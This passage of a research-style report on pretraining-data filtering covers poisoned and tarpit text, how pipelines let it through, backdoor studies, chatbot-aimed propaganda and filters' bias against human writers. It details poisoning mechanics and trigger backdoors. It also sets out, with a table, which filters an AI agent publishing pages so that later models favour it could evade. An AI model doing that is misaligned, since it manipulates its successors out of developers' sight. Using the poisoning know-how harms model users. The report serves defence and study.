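Poison Fountain's text survived FineWeb's and C4's pipelines more often than pages from the raw crawl did, mainly because most of the raw crawl is not in English. Compared with crawl pages that pass the language filter, the poisoned text survived FineWeb's pipeline less than half as often and C4's about as often.

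Survival also depends on genre. FineWeb's pipeline removes nearly all technical documentation, keeping 0.3% of the real documentation and 1.6% of the poisoned text in that style. About nine in ten of the poisoned documents that survived must therefore have been in other styles, such as news. One rule about the form of the text accounts for 97.2% of the removals of Poison Fountain's text, and it removes real documentation even more often.

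The DCLM-baseline figures can't show whether that pipeline detects poison, because it rejects nearly all text. The 0.1% survival rate is one document out of 968, so the true rate could be as high as about 0.6%, which is above the rates for the raw crawl and for real documentation. The pipeline rejected almost 99% of the pages that FineWeb had already accepted, and Nepenthes's incoherent prose survived slightly more often than those pages.

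### Why each stage needs its own count

DCLM's quality classifier, tested on its own, would have kept 42.6% of Poison Fountain's text, but the full pipeline let only one document through, probably because earlier rules remove most of the documentation before the classifier scores it.

The same thing happened with Iocaine, whose pages contain only titles, metadata and links. The classifier scored 89.7% of them above its threshold, but none of them reached the classifier in the full pipeline. Language identification removed 93.9% and the rules removed the rest.

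In both cases, simple early steps made up for a serious weakness in a later one. A builder who relaxes those steps could lose this protection without noticing. Nemotron-CC's pipeline, for example, exempts high-scoring pages from the usual rules, so it relies on its classifiers in the same cases where DCLM's proved unreliable in these tests.

### Format decided survival

None of the pipelines checks whether a page is true. Annotators read 158 Poison Fountain texts and found at least one defect in 69.6% of them. FineWeb's pipeline kept 27 of the 158, and 23 of those (85%) were defective. The sample is too small to show that filtering raised the share of defective text, but it gives no sign that filtering lowered it. StarCoder2's pipeline barely changed the share of defective code.

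Pages from a third tarpit, built by a blogger, passed the filters much more often than pages from Iocaine and Nepenthes. FineWeb's pipeline kept 69.1% of its archived pages and C4's kept 63.6%, although their text is just as meaningless. To find out why, the team copied the format of these pages, filled it with its own generated nonsense and changed one feature at a time. The share of pages that FineWeb's pipeline kept ranged from 0% to 91.9%, depending on the format.

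The cleanest comparison uses three poisoning attacks that had changed models' behavior in earlier research. Zhang and colleagues paired each poisoned document with its original, so the two differed only in the poison. Survival rates for the poisoned and original versions never differed by more than 6.4 percentage points, and in some tests the poisoned version survived more often.

Searching for known errors also did poorly. Poison Fountain writes new text for every request, and each error the annotators confirmed appeared only once in the 2,000 responses. The material that recurred was clean, such as licence text and real names.

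The second is to have language models look for defects. The team gave six models the annotators' instructions and measured agreement on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. The models' agreement with the human labels ranged from 0.16 to 0.57, while the annotators' agreement with one another was 0.92. The models missed logical errors most often, because finding them requires reading the whole document. Five of the six models were open-weight and the other was GPT-5.4-mini. The best current models might do better, but running one over billions of pages would be expensive.

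### One tarpit page in FineWeb

Common Crawl's snapshots from January to June 2026 contain 564 distinct documents from three sites that Reddit users had identified as serving text meant to mislead a model. Of these, 495 came from Nepenthes, 55 from the blogger's tarpit and 14 from Poison Fountain.

Builders could block sites that people identify in this way, but they would miss a lot of tool output. Of the tool output the team found in the archive, 88.5% (4,353 documents) came from two sites that none of the Reddit posts had mentioned, both run by Iocaine's developer.

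The team also searched FineWeb itself. The released corpus covered crawls up to June 2025, and of the three disclosed sites, only Nepenthes had pages in those crawls. Two of the crawls held 36 Nepenthes pages, and FineWeb had kept one. FineWeb's language filter had given that page a 98.5% chance of being English.

Finding one page is about what the reproduced pipeline predicts, since it kept 3.0% of the archived Nepenthes pages, and 3.0% of 36 is 1.1. The match is reassuring but weak evidence, because finding no pages or three would also have been unsurprising. One page of nonsense among hundreds of millions is very unlikely to affect a model. The team did not train any models on the tools' output, so its results don't show whether a larger amount would affect one.

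### Text planted in comments

Graf and colleagues studied text that an outsider adds to someone else's page. Their method, HalfLife, estimates the chance that such text reaches a training corpus by multiplying three probabilities:

1. The page has comments. The team found them on 3.4% of 181,857 pages from a December 2025 crawl.
2. The planted text is still there after software extracts the page's text. This was true 71.9% of the time.
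3. The page then survives the filters, which 5.5% did.

The result is 0.034 × 0.719 × 0.055 = 0.00134, or 0.13%. In other words, out of 100,000 crawled pages, 3,400 would have comments, about 2,445 would still contain the planted text after extraction, and about 134 would survive filtering. (The paper's introduction gives 0.15%.)

The researchers posted nothing on real sites. Instead, they replaced existing comments in stored copies of pages with questions and answers averaging 37.5 words.

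The 0.13% is more of an upper bound than a prediction, because it assumes that someone plants text on every page with comments. In a related count, only about 23% of pages with comments let people post without an account. Counting only those pages would lower the estimate to about 0.03%, and some of those sites probably block automated posts.

The figure is also a share of crawled pages, and the share of the finished corpus could be higher because the filters remove most clean pages too. Filtering kept 7.2% of pages with their natural comments. If it kept all other pages at that rate, about 1.9% of the remaining pages would contain the planted text. Graf and colleagues compare their 0.13% with Wikipedia's 0.067% share of the documents in Olmo 3's data, but their figure is for a crawl before filtering, while Olmo 3's data is a finished collection.

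Deduplication did not affect whether the comments survived. The team used MinHash, which compares whole documents, and a short comment is only a small part of a page. If the same 38-word comment appears on two otherwise different 750-word pages, the pages share 34 of their 1,458 distinct five-word sequences. That is a similarity of 2.3%, far too low for MinHash to match them. A search for repeated passages would be more likely to find identical comments.

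Revising the planted text did not make it significantly more likely to survive filtering either. Natural comments survived at a similar rate to the planted text, and both results suggest that the filters respond mainly to the rest of the page.

The same method can also rule out a route into the corpus. Graf and colleagues examined more than a million advertising slots on 330,567 archived pages and found no text advertisements. They also loaded 10,000 pages in a browser, as some crawlers do, and found no text from advertisers in the slots they inspected. Corpus builders therefore have little reason to worry about poisoned text in automatically placed advertisements, at least with these kinds of crawler.

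Some pipelines also have a language model rewrite pages, which removes some kinds of poison much better than others. When a model rewrote pages in the style of Wikipedia, claims that one company was better than another survived in 65.3% of documents, while strings of random characters survived in only 1.2%. A rewriting model is supposed to preserve what a page says, so it also preserves false claims written in ordinary prose.

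### What the planted text did to models

To see whether planted text changes a model, Graf and colleagues trained models of five sizes on web text mixed with claims favouring one company over a rival, such as Boeing over Airbus. The planted text made up 0.001%, 0.01% or 0.1% of the training tokens. They then tested each model on pairs of sentences that differed only in which company they praised, and recorded how often the model gave a higher probability to the sentence praising the favoured company.

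Models trained without the planted text preferred the company it favoured 51% to 57% of the time. The table shows how many percentage points the planted text added to that rate, before and after the team tuned the models on chat and safety examples.

| Model size | Before, 0.001% | Before, 0.01% | Before, 0.1% | After, 0.001% | After, 0.01% | After, 0.1% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 65 million | 3.0 | 9.5 | 18.6 | 1.8 | 5.5 | 7.4 |
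| 150 million | 4.7 | 16.0 | 20.1 | 3.1 | 5.3 | 5.6 |
| 260 million | 6.5 | 15.1 | 19.6 | 4.2 | 2.9 | 4.9 |
| 709 million | 11.1 | 17.6 | 20.7 | 1.5 | 2.7 | 0.9 |
| 1.3 billion | 11.2 | 18.7 | 19.0 | 2.3 | 3.3 | 2.6 |

Before tuning, the planted text had a clear effect, even at one token in 100,000. At that rate, the effect was larger in larger models. But the team trained larger models on more text, so the largest was trained on 20 times as many planted tokens as the smallest. The result therefore doesn't show that larger models are easier to influence.

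Tuning removed most of the effect, especially in the larger models. At the highest rate, the smallest model kept 40% of the shift and the largest kept 14%. Each score comes from only 20 test comparisons per pair of companies, so the remaining differences of one to three points could be due to chance.

The two lower rates are more realistic. A 38-word comment is about 5% of a 750-word page, so if 0.13% of the documents in a corpus contained one, the planted text would make up roughly 0.007% of the words. The experiment also repeated the same 40 examples for each pair of companies, while a real campaign might use more varied text.

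Later training may not weaken the effect of every kind of planted text, so a builder shouldn't count on it to undo the harm from text the filters missed. In *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning* (2026), one kind of planted text had a stronger effect on the larger models after later training than before it, while another kind had almost no effect at any stage.

### Poison that a classifier caught

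Filters catch some poisoned text. In *Winter Soldier*, Bouaziz, Usunier and colleagues (2025) developed a way for dataset owners to check whether someone has trained a model on their data. The owner adds passages that teach the model a secret response to a secret prompt, neither of which appears in the data. These passages made the secret detectable in models of up to 1.4 billion parameters while taking up less than 0.005% of the training tokens, and they did not lower the models' benchmark scores.

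The team ran a quality classifier from NVIDIA over the data, and it marked all of these passages as low quality. This is unsurprising, since the passages are word salad. One includes the phrase "to a better the way to the authoritative East vs Adam". An algorithm chose the words for their effect on the model's parameters, and the researchers did not try to make them readable.

The result fits the others, since the classifier could reject these passages for their style alone. Bouaziz and colleagues don't report how much clean text the classifier would have rejected.

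### How a builder can run such a test

A builder can combine the best features of these studies in one test:

1. Write documents with known faults, such as false claims about an invented company, so that a leak into training would do little harm.
2. Pair each one with a clean version of the same page that differs only in the fault.
3. Put both versions into a sample of raw web pages, and keep the list of which is which in a separate file.
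4. Run the full pipeline in its normal order and record which stage removes each document.
5. Compare the survival of the two sets at every stage, then take out the survivors before training.

Suppose a builder seeds 2,000 pairs and gets the following result. (The numbers are invented.)

| Stage | Faulty documents left | Clean documents left |
|---|---|---|
| Start | 2,000 | 2,000 |
| After extraction | 1,900 | 1,900 |
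| After the rules | 600 | 610 |
| After the quality classifier | 280 | 290 |
| After an experimental fact check | 40 | 270 |

The rules removed 1,300 faulty documents, more than any other stage, but they also removed almost as many clean ones. Only the fact check was selective, keeping 14% of the faulty documents that reached it and 93% of the clean ones. Overall, 2% of the faulty documents survived, and a builder who looked only at that figure would attribute most of the pipeline's success to the rules.

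When few documents survive filtering, a test needs many seeded documents. A builder would need about 3,200 documents in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference between survival rates of 5.5% and 7.2%, the rates for planted and natural comments. For the same chance of telling 0.1% from 0.2%, the builder would need over 23,000 in each group. Matched pairs can reduce these numbers because differences between pages then affect both groups equally.

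If none of 1,000 seeded documents survives filtering, the true survival rate could still be about 0.3%. At that rate, 3,000 of every million published pages would remain in the corpus. The number of survivors can matter more than their share, since *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (2025) finds that poisoning a larger model doesn't take many more documents.

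Deduplication needs a separate test, because a small sample contains few of the copies found in a full crawl. The builder should include some sets of near-copies among the seeded documents and compare all the seeded documents with the whole corpus. If the pipeline repeats high-scoring pages, as Olmo 3's does, the builder should also count how many times each surviving document would appear in training.

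*Beam Model Technical Report* describes choosing filters for each kind of web text through repeated rounds of search and review. A builder who works this way could run the same seeded documents through every round. They would need to add to the set regularly, because it only tests the filters against kinds of text that someone thought to include.

A builder can also leave harmless planted text in the training data to study its effect. For their French and English models, Godey and colleagues added 25,600 documents designed to make a model switch from English to French after a particular sequence of three Latin words, and another 25,600 for a switch to German. Each document appeared once during training. The team could then test the finished models on 1,000 new documents containing the trigger. This measures how planted text affects a model in a normal training run, whereas survival rates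 measure only whether the text gets into the corpus.

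## Judging the risk from AI agents that publish for their own ends

The misleading text in those tests came from a few known tools or from the researchers themselves. An AI agent is a language model with software that lets it browse, open accounts and publish without a person approving each step. It could produce text with fewer giveaways, either for a hidden operator or for an aim of its own, such as making later models favour it. No one seems to have documented the second case. The pages would look the same to a corpus builder in both cases, so it makes sense to ask which signals would still expose them.

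### Which signals remain

An agent can run on an open-weight model with no watermark, write a new page each time, and copy the tone of the site it posts on. The table covers each filter.

| Filter | What it relies on | What is left if an agent wrote the text |
|---|---|---|
| Watermark check | A pattern the model's operator adds | Nothing, if the model has no watermark |
| Blocklist | Known addresses | Nothing on a new site, until someone reports it |
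| Spam rules | Odd form or repetition | Very little, because the text is fluent |
| Deduplication | Shared wording | Similar meaning, if many pages make the same point |
| Quality classifier | Style | Very little, and a tidy style may raise the score |
| AI-text detector | Word choice and predictability | Some signal, depending on the detector and the model |
| Source checks | Site history and posting patterns | Most of the signal, for a site the agent runs itself |
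| Fact check | False claims | All of it for false text, none for true but one-sided text |

The filters used for open corpora are public, so an agent could read them too. Graf and colleagues assume that an attacker can run public filters on drafts but note that no one has measured how much the extra information helps.

AI-text detectors are less useful here than the table suggests. Even a perfect one would flag the agent's page along with the quarter of the crawl that contains other machine-written text, most of it harmless. Deleting everything flagged would remove the agent's page, but few builders accept losing that much text.

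Site history is harder to fake than good writing. A site that appeared last month lacks the fifteen years of snapshots that a newspaper might have. This signal fails when someone buys an old domain, or when an agent comments on a site that other people run. In the second case, a filter can still check for changes between snapshots and unusual patterns in the comments.

Posting patterns are easiest to spot when a publisher relies on volume. The Pravda network's roughly 150 sites published over 3.6 million articles in 2024, according to the Alliance for Securing Democracy. That is about 66 a day per site, which few newsrooms could match. A corpus builder could notice this from dates and site maps without evaluating the text. An agent that needed only a few hundred pages would be much harder to detect this way.

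Factual error is the signal most closely tied to the harm, but no public pipeline checks for it. A fact check could also miss pages that argue for an opinion, such as that one airline is more comfortable than another.

### How few documents a backdoor needs

The number of pages therefore matters a great deal. The best evidence comes from *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, in which Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) trained 72 models from scratch, with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion or 13 billion parameters. Half of the models trained on about 20 tokens per parameter. The other half, which all had 600 million or 2 billion parameters, trained on half or double that amount. The researchers scattered 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents at random through the training data. Each document contained ordinary text followed by a trigger phrase and random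 tokens, to teach the model to produce gibberish whenever the trigger appeared.

The backdoor worked at every model size with 250 documents, but not with 100. The 250 documents came to about 420,000 tokens, which was 0.0035% of the training text for the smallest model and 0.00016% for the largest. Training the largest model on over 20 times as much clean text as the smallest gave it no noticeable protection.

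The team found the same pattern with a backdoor that makes a model switch from English to German, and with one added by fine-tuning that makes a finished model obey harmful requests after a trigger. In both cases, the attack's success depended mainly on the number of poisoned examples and hardly at all on their share of the training data.

The result has several limits:

- The largest training run used 260 billion tokens. FineWeb has almost 60 times as many, and no one has tested whether the number stays constant at that scale.
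- The team put the documents directly into the training data, with no filters in the way. Long runs of random tokens are the kind of text that filters remove best.
- Further training on clean text slowly weakened the language-switching backdoor.
- The team did not test whether the pretraining backdoors survive the later training that turns a model into a chatbot.
- Both pretraining backdoors were simple. A more complex behaviour, such as misusing a tool in one particular situation, may need more examples.

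Filters raise the number of attempts an attacker needs, but that number may still be achievable. At the 0.13% inclusion rate that Graf and colleagues estimated for comments, an attacker would have to try about 190,000 pages to get 250 documents into a corpus. Graf and colleagues consider that feasible with automated commenting.

### Whether the effect survives later training

Zhang, Rando and colleagues (2024) tested whether the effects of poisoning survive later training in *Persistent Pre-Training Poisoning of LLMs*. They trained models of 604 million to 7 billion parameters on 100 billion tokens, with 0.1% of the tokens poisoned in most runs. They then tuned the models to be helpful and safe, using example answers and pairs of better and worse answers. The table shows which effects remained after tuning.

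| Planted behaviour | Needs a trigger | Measurable after later training |
|---|---|---|
| Producing gibberish | Yes | Yes |
| Repeating the user's private prompt | Yes | Yes |
| Obeying harmful requests | Yes | No |
| Preferring one product, or stating a false fact | No | Yes |

The gibberish backdoor was the strongest. Some poisoned models produced gibberish for every prompt that contained the trigger. Without the trigger, their output looked no different from a clean model's, so ordinary testing would be unlikely to find the problem. The team tested only this backdoor at lower poisoning rates, and it persisted when 0.001% of the tokens were poisoned.

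For the other behaviours, the evidence covers only the 0.1% rate. In a corpus the size of FineWeb, that would be 15 billion tokens, or about 9 million documents as long as those in the later study. Whether an attacker could reach this rate through Wikipedia alone depends on Wikipedia's share of the corpus. Zhang, Rando and colleagues argue that it is possible, because Wikipedia made up 4.3% of their source corpus and an earlier estimate put 6.5% of its text within an attacker's reach. But Wikipedia and Wikibooks supply only 0.04% of the more recent Olmo 3's final mixture, so the same edits would poison about 0.003% of it.

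The two studies that planted preferences also differ on how much of the effect survives tuning. At a planting rate of 0.1%, Zhang, Rando and colleagues found a consistent bias after tuning, while Graf and colleagues found that tuning removed most of the effect in their larger models. Different tuning data may explain this, but no one has checked.

### Backdoors and common beliefs

Backdoors and beliefs probably respond so differently because of what else the corpus contains. A rare trigger appears only in the poisoned documents, so the model has no other evidence about what should follow it, and adding a trillion tokens of clean text does not contradict those documents.

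Planted pages are likely to affect a model much more when their subject is obscure, because they make up a larger share of what the corpus contains about it. Suppose someone publishes 250 pages praising a company. If the corpus has a million other pages about that company, the planted pages are 0.025% of the total. If it has only 300 others, they are 45%.

Small companies, local politics and languages with little text online are therefore the most likely targets for a publisher with limited means. Graf and colleagues make the same point about languages. The overall share of poisoned text in a corpus can also be misleading, because text that makes up a negligible share of the corpus may be most of what it contains on one topic.

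Shifting a model's belief has an advantage for the publisher: it needs no trigger, so it affects anyone who asks about the subject. That also makes the change easier to find. A developer can ask the model about a list of companies and compare its answers with an earlier model's, but can't search for a trigger without knowing roughly what it looks like.

### Traits passed on through unrelated text

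Unlike both of these attacks, subliminal learning uses text that doesn't contain what the model will learn. Cloud and colleagues described it in 2025, and Gisler, He and Qiu (2026), in *You Didn't Have to Say It like That*, summarise the main experiment. Cloud's team told a "teacher" model to love owls and then had it write sequences of numbers. They removed anything that referred to the trait and fine-tuned a "student" copy of the same model on the rest. The student then named owls as its favourite animal 48 percentage points more often. Harmful tendencies also passed through numbers, even after the researchers removed numbers with bad associations.

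*Slow Decay and Silenced Expression* (Vo, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) reports that the effect occurred in those experiments only when the student had the same base model as the teacher or one that behaved very similarly. One explanation is that a model's parameters link unrelated things, so making some numbers more likely also makes "owl" more likely. A model with different parameters would have different links.

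Later work has shown that ordinary sentences can also pass on a trait. Gisler and colleagues used an animal-loving teacher model to paraphrase sentences about other subjects, such as software updates. They kept only paraphrases that another model judged faithful and that contained no words related to the animal. A student fine-tuned on 10,000 of them preferred dolphins 19 points more often than one trained on a neutral model's paraphrases. When the sentences insulted dolphins, the increase was still 18 points. However, the effect was strong for only two of the five animals, and the teacher and student were the same model.

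Other follow-ups suggest that the effect is fragile. Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, found it with LoRA, a form of fine-tuning that trains a small add-on and leaves the model's own parameters fixed, but not when they trained all the parameters. It also depended on the prompt. In one setting, the share of answers naming a wolf rose from 8.9% to 50.4% when the test used the same standing instructions as the training, but only to 12.9% when it used none. *Cross-Trait Transfer in Subliminal Learning* (2026) also calls the effect brittle, citing two other studies.

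Vo and colleagues tested whether a trait fades as models train on one another's output. They fine-tuned ten generations, each from a fresh copy of the same base model, on number sequences from the previous generation. The share of answers mentioning owls fell from 100% in the teacher to 56% in the first student and 21% in the tenth. When the team removed the standing instructions, the tenth generation never mentioned owls, but measurements of its internal activity still showed the trait, which a test of behaviour alone would have missed.

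There are good reasons to expect little subliminal learning in pretraining, though no one has tested this on a mixed web crawl. A new model starts from random parameters, so it shares no base with the agent that wrote a page. Pretraining also changes all the parameters, as did the tests in which the effect disappeared. The risk is greater when developers fine-tune a model on text from related models, but in that case they usually know which model wrote the text.

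The main exception is a related method that doesn't need a shared base model. In *Phantom Transfer*, Draganov, Dur and colleagues (2026) passed a hidden sentiment between model families during fine-tuning despite every data filter they tried. Success depended on the share of affected examples, not their number, and one agent's share of the text on the web would normally be tiny.

Filtering by content is limited here because no single page contains anything objectionable. Checks on whole datasets may do better. *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization* (2026) presents a method for recovering a description of the hidden trait from the data, including in some cases where the effect crosses between models. The method was tested on fine-tuning datasets, which are far smaller than a crawl. Draganov and colleagues recommend combining such checks with records of where text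 came from and tests of the finished model.

### Campaigns that already write for models

People already publish text for models to read. The American Sunlight Project, a research group, concluded that the Pravda network seemed aimed more at chatbots than at human readers (Axios, *Russian disinformation floods AI chatbots, study finds*, 2025).

Other campaigns imitate the kinds of sources people trust. *Russia's wiki warfare tries to distort reality, documents show* (Baker and Bengani, 2026) describes 73 leaked files from the Social Design Agency, a Moscow firm under Western sanctions. The files include plans for Wikipedia-style reference sites, news outlets and fake think tanks meant to shape what people and chatbots say about politics. The plans don't show that the firm built all the sites or that the sites worked.

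Orr Bueno (2026) reports in *Fake Think Tanks, AI Influence Campaigns, and the Outbreak Nobody Is Watching* that a marketing firm working for the Israeli government set up one such think tank, the Hanover Institute for Public Policy. It published more than 100 reports without bylines in little more than a week. AI wrote the essays, according to Gault (2026) in *Israel Is Running a Synthetic Think Tank to Influence AI Search Results*. This resembles what a hidden operator might do with an agent, but people chose the aim and paid for the work.

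There is much less evidence that such text reaches a model's training data. DFRLab gave Llama 3.1 405B, a large open-weight model from Meta, the opening of a 2023 article from the Russian state outlet RT about biological laboratories in Ukraine. The model completed the article almost word for word. Common Crawl had archived that article at least 17 times. The same test recovered nothing from Reliable Russian News, a site with nearly 10,000 archived pages. Meta may have filtered those pages out, or the model may have trained on them without memorising them.

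Whether a network's articles reach a training corpus also depends on chance and web design. Many sites in Glassbridge, a pro-China network, load their articles with JavaScript, which Common Crawl doesn't run, so its archive holds only empty pages for those sites. DFRLab could not run its test on the Pravda network, because most of that network's articles are newer than the model's training data.

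### What chatbot audits measure

Audits of chatbots' answers can't fill this gap, because most chatbots now search the web before they answer. Filtering a pretraining corpus does nothing about a page that a chatbot finds in a search. The results also vary enormously with the questions:

- NewsGuard, a company that rates news sites, found in 2025 that chatbots echoed the Pravda network's claims a third of the time.
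- UTS (2025) cites a study of four chatbots in which 5% of answers repeated disinformation and 8% referred to Kremlin-linked sites.
- Bergmanis-Korāts, Tampere and Fillies (2026), in *LLM grooming, measured*, examined 18,263 answers about Latvia's election. Answers in Russian cited sources owned or influenced by hostile states 34.6% of the time, compared with 9.8% in English and 4.0% in Latvian.
- GDI's *Russia benefitting from Data Voids to influence LLMs* (2026) chose subjects with little or no mainstream coverage. Two models repeated contested or false claims in about seven in ten answers.
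- Greene and Shapiro (2026), in *Are Chatbots Spreading Propaganda?*, found that leading chatbots repeat Kremlin propaganda much less than earlier work suggested, and question it more than half the time when they do present it.

Greene and Shapiro say the early estimates were higher mainly because they came from small samples of models and questions. But the GDI result suggests that problems can be serious on neglected subjects even when the average is low, for much the same reason that planted pages matter more on those subjects in pretraining. Bergmanis-Korāts and colleagues attribute the differences between languages mainly to how the assistants retrieve sources.

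### The case for and against worrying about agents

Sceptics can point out that people set the aims of every documented campaign, even where AI wrote the text. An agent acting for itself would also have to wait months for its pages to be crawled, pass the filters and shape a model, with little feedback. The pages' influence would then have to survive further training. The agent would need an aim that lasted that long and a reason to care about a future model. Publishing to influence search results would work much sooner, so even a self-interested agent would probably try that first.

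The lack of known cases is weak evidence that none exist, because few people could detect one. Researchers identified the Pravda network partly by its size, but a few hundred fluent pages planted by an agent could pass for a small business's blog. Builders also rarely publish what their pipelines remove. Later training is unreliable protection, since it removed some planted behaviours and left others.

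Hidden operators are a more immediate concern than agents acting for their own ends. These operators already have motives, money and working examples, and agents let them write more varied text with fewer staff. Checking the history of sites, looking for bursts of publishing on obscure subjects, and testing finished models for unexplained preferences would help against both threats. Builders can therefore start on these defences without first settling whether rogue agents are likely.

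## Counting the human writing and diversity that filters discard

Each filter against machine-written or planted text also removes some ordinary human writing, and the loss affects some writers and subjects more than others. Researchers have measured this for word lists, quality classifiers and AI-text detectors, though many of the filters they tested are now several years old.

### Word lists

C4 drops pages using a list of obscenities that was originally used to keep those words out of a search engine's suggestions. In *Documenting Large Webtext Corpora*, Dodge, Sap and colleagues (2021) compared C4 with a version built without the list. They sorted 100,000 of the removed pages into 50 clusters by subject and found that only 31% of the pages were in largely sexual clusters. Other clusters covered science, medicine, law and politics. They also read 50 pages that mentioned "lesbian" or "gay"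 and found that 22% of the "lesbian" pages and 36% of the "gay" pages were neither offensive nor sexual.

The list also removed some varieties of English much more often than others:

| Most likely variety of English | Share of pages removed |
|---|---|
| African American | 42% |
| Hispanic-aligned | 32% |
| White-aligned | 6.2% |
| Other | 7.2% |

These labels come from a program that used 60 million tweets and US census data to learn which words are typical of different areas, so they describe a page's vocabulary, not its author. *Data Caricatures* (Deas, Vente and colleagues, 2025) tested how well the program works on C4. Three native speakers of African American Language (the paper's term) read 1,054 pages that the program had labelled as that variety. They found recognisable features of it in 44.7% of the pages to which the program gave a probability of 50% to 60%, but in only 23.0%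 of those above 90%. Many of the others were lists of search terms and rappers' names, so some of the text behind the 42% figure was probably spam.

Deas and colleagues found that the word list removed 37% of the pages that the program labelled African American Language, compared with 7.6% of all pages.

Stranisci, Pranav and colleagues (2026), in *Epistemic Injustice in Language Models*, applied two toxicity classifiers, a list of slurs and C4's list to a crawl from 2024. Two linguistics students then read 500 sentences and would have kept 88.5% of those the filters flagged. One of these described how to scrape a wart to examine it, and the toxicity classifier from the Dolma corpus had flagged it. The sample was chosen to include many sentences on which automated systems disagreed, so 88.5% isn't an error rate for the whole crawl.

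The same audit compared groups of people mentioned in the text, using only sentences that at least one of the four filters had flagged. Among these, C4's word list flagged 76.8% of the sentences about transgender people and 48.5% of those about cisgender people, compared with 61.4% for women and 47.3% for men. The word list is therefore more sensitive to some subjects than the other filters are, but these figures don't measure how often mentioning a group leads to a page's removal.

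### Quality classifiers and school newspapers

Quality classifiers can also favour some writers over others. *Whose Language Counts as High Quality?* (Gururangan, Card and colleagues, 2022) rebuilt the classifier that OpenAI used for GPT-3 in 2020 and ran it on 910,000 articles from the student newspapers of 1,410 American high schools, published between 2010 and 2019. School newspapers are useful for this because their authors vary widely while the type of publication stays the same, and public records describe the area around each school.

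The team then estimated how each feature of a school or its area related to its newspaper's average score, with the other features held constant. Scores run from 0 to 100 here:

- A school in an entirely urban county scored 6.9 points higher than one in an entirely rural county.
- An extra 17 percentage points of local adults with degrees added about 1 point.
- Doubling local home values added about 1 point.
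- Quadrupling the number of students added about 1 point.

These effects are modest, and all the features together explain only 14% of the variation between schools. An article's subject mattered far more. Opinion pieces about Donald Trump and the presidential election scored 35 points higher than those about food. Writing in the first or second person lowered the score by 5 points.

The scores are also a poor measure of accuracy. The team scored about 17,600 articles from news outlets with good and bad records on factual reporting and found no significant difference between the two groups. A builder who accepts losing some rural or informal writing may therefore not get more reliable text in return.

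### Whose websites the filters remove

Few web pages include information about their authors, but many sites have an "about" page. Lucy, Gururangan and colleagues (2024), in *AboutMe*, used these pages to identify the subject, location and type of owner of 10.3 million sites, along with the jobs and other roles that individual owners named. They then tested ten filters on one other page from each site. The table shows how often Gopher's rules (2021) removed these pages.

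| Comparison | Lower removal rate | Higher removal rate |
|---|---|---|
| Subject | Law, 19% | Fashion, 47% |
| Owner's role | Counsellor, 16% | Jewellery designer, 42% |
| Region | Northern Europe, 26% | Eastern Asia, 31% |
| Type of owner | Individual, 25.9% | Organisation, 28.3% |

Lucy and colleagues found that nearly all ten filters disfavoured organisations' pages, even among pages on the same subject. They had expected the opposite, because organisations can afford editors. Organisations' pages tend to be shorter and more repetitive, and many list products.

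The learned classifiers selected more unevenly across groups of authors. When the team used a classifier like GPT-3's to remove the lowest-scoring 10% of pages, it removed 33% of all pages by home inspectors. When the team kept only the top-scoring 10%, the same classifier kept 38% of all pages by news correspondents. Much of this unevenness comes from the pages' topics, so ranking pages only against others on the same topic, as the Olmo 3 team did, should reduce it.

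All four language filters scored pages from Asia lower than pages from other continents, even after the researchers accounted for topic and length. One filter removed pages from Eastern Asia 2.4 times as often as pages from Northern Europe. Sometimes it mistook names of people, places or products for another language, and sometimes the page did mix languages. AI-text detectors may also misclassify mixed-language pages, since the detector Open Pangram makes many mistakes on bilingual ones.

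### Newer filters

Deas and colleagues tested 16 language, toxicity and quality filters, including recent ones, on web pages that the dialect program had classified with at least 80% confidence. Thirteen of the filters were more likely to remove African American Language than White Mainstream English. The pages in African American Language were about a third shorter on average, which may explain part of the gap, and the program's mistakes probably explain some of it too.

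The share of documents that the program labelled as African American Language also falls as filtering becomes stricter, from 0.18% in the lightly filtered RedPajama-v2 corpus to 0.03% in FineWeb, 0.01% in DCLM-baseline and 0.0009% in FineWeb-Edu. The last figure is unsurprising, because FineWeb-Edu's classifier selects school material. But if a builder repeats the highest-scoring pages in training, the model would see very little everyday speech in them.

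Loosening the filters would not necessarily bring back good examples of African American Language. Of the C4 texts in which the readers found its features, they judged that 51% were probably not written by native speakers. Some came from companies imitating the style on social media. A builder who wants to represent the variety well may do better to add suitable sources, with advice from people who speak it.

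### Detectors and non-native writers

AI-text detectors also discard human writing, about 30,000 pages in the earlier example of a million English-only pages. Researchers disagree about whether these losses fall mainly on people writing in a second language.

The concern comes largely from Liang, Yuksekgonul and colleagues (2023), in *GPT detectors are biased against non-native English writers*. They ran seven detectors on 91 TOEFL (Test of English as a Foreign Language) essays from a Chinese forum and 88 essays by American eighth-graders. On average, the detectors wrongly flagged 61% of the TOEFL essays as machine-generated, but almost none of the American ones. All seven flagged the same 18 TOEFL essays, which were unusually predictable to a language model. A limited vocabulary could explain this, since it makes the next word easier to guess.

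This was a serious failure by those detectors, but it is weak evidence about current ones. The samples were small, and the two groups of writers differed in age, task and country as well as in native language.

Later studies give a more mixed picture. *AI-written admissions essays are widespread but penalized* tested two commercial detectors on applications submitted to an American master's programme before ChatGPT's release. GPTZero wrongly flagged at least one essay from 0.8% of applicants, and Pangram did so for 0.3%. The researchers found no evidence of a higher rate among international applicants or those who had taken an English test. However, there were so few errors that they could have missed a small difference, and applicants to a competitive programme may write better English than most second-language writers.

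Open detectors vary much more. Park, Jeong and Kim (2026), in *Style as a Confound*, tested 13 of them on academic manuscripts that non-native speakers had sent to an editing company. On manuscripts from before ChatGPT, four detectors wrongly flagged fewer than 1%, while six flagged at least 88%. Binoculars flagged almost none. The study has no comparable manuscripts by native speakers, so these rates don't show bias against non-native writers. A detector that flags every manuscript may simply have an unsuitable threshold. (One of the three researchers works for the editing company, which supplied the data.)

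Comparing each manuscript with its professionally edited version is more informative because the author and content stay the same. Editing raised the share flagged by Fast-DetectGPT from 25% to 32%, but lowered the share flagged by another detector, MAGE, from 17% to 8%. The detectors were therefore reacting to style as well as authorship, and in opposite directions. Corpus builders can't know whether a detector is more or less likely to flag polished English without testing it.

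None of these studies tests ordinary web pages by non-native writers. A suitable test set would be pages from before ChatGPT on sites whose owners say where they live, like those that Lucy and colleagues collected.

### Languages with few labelled examples

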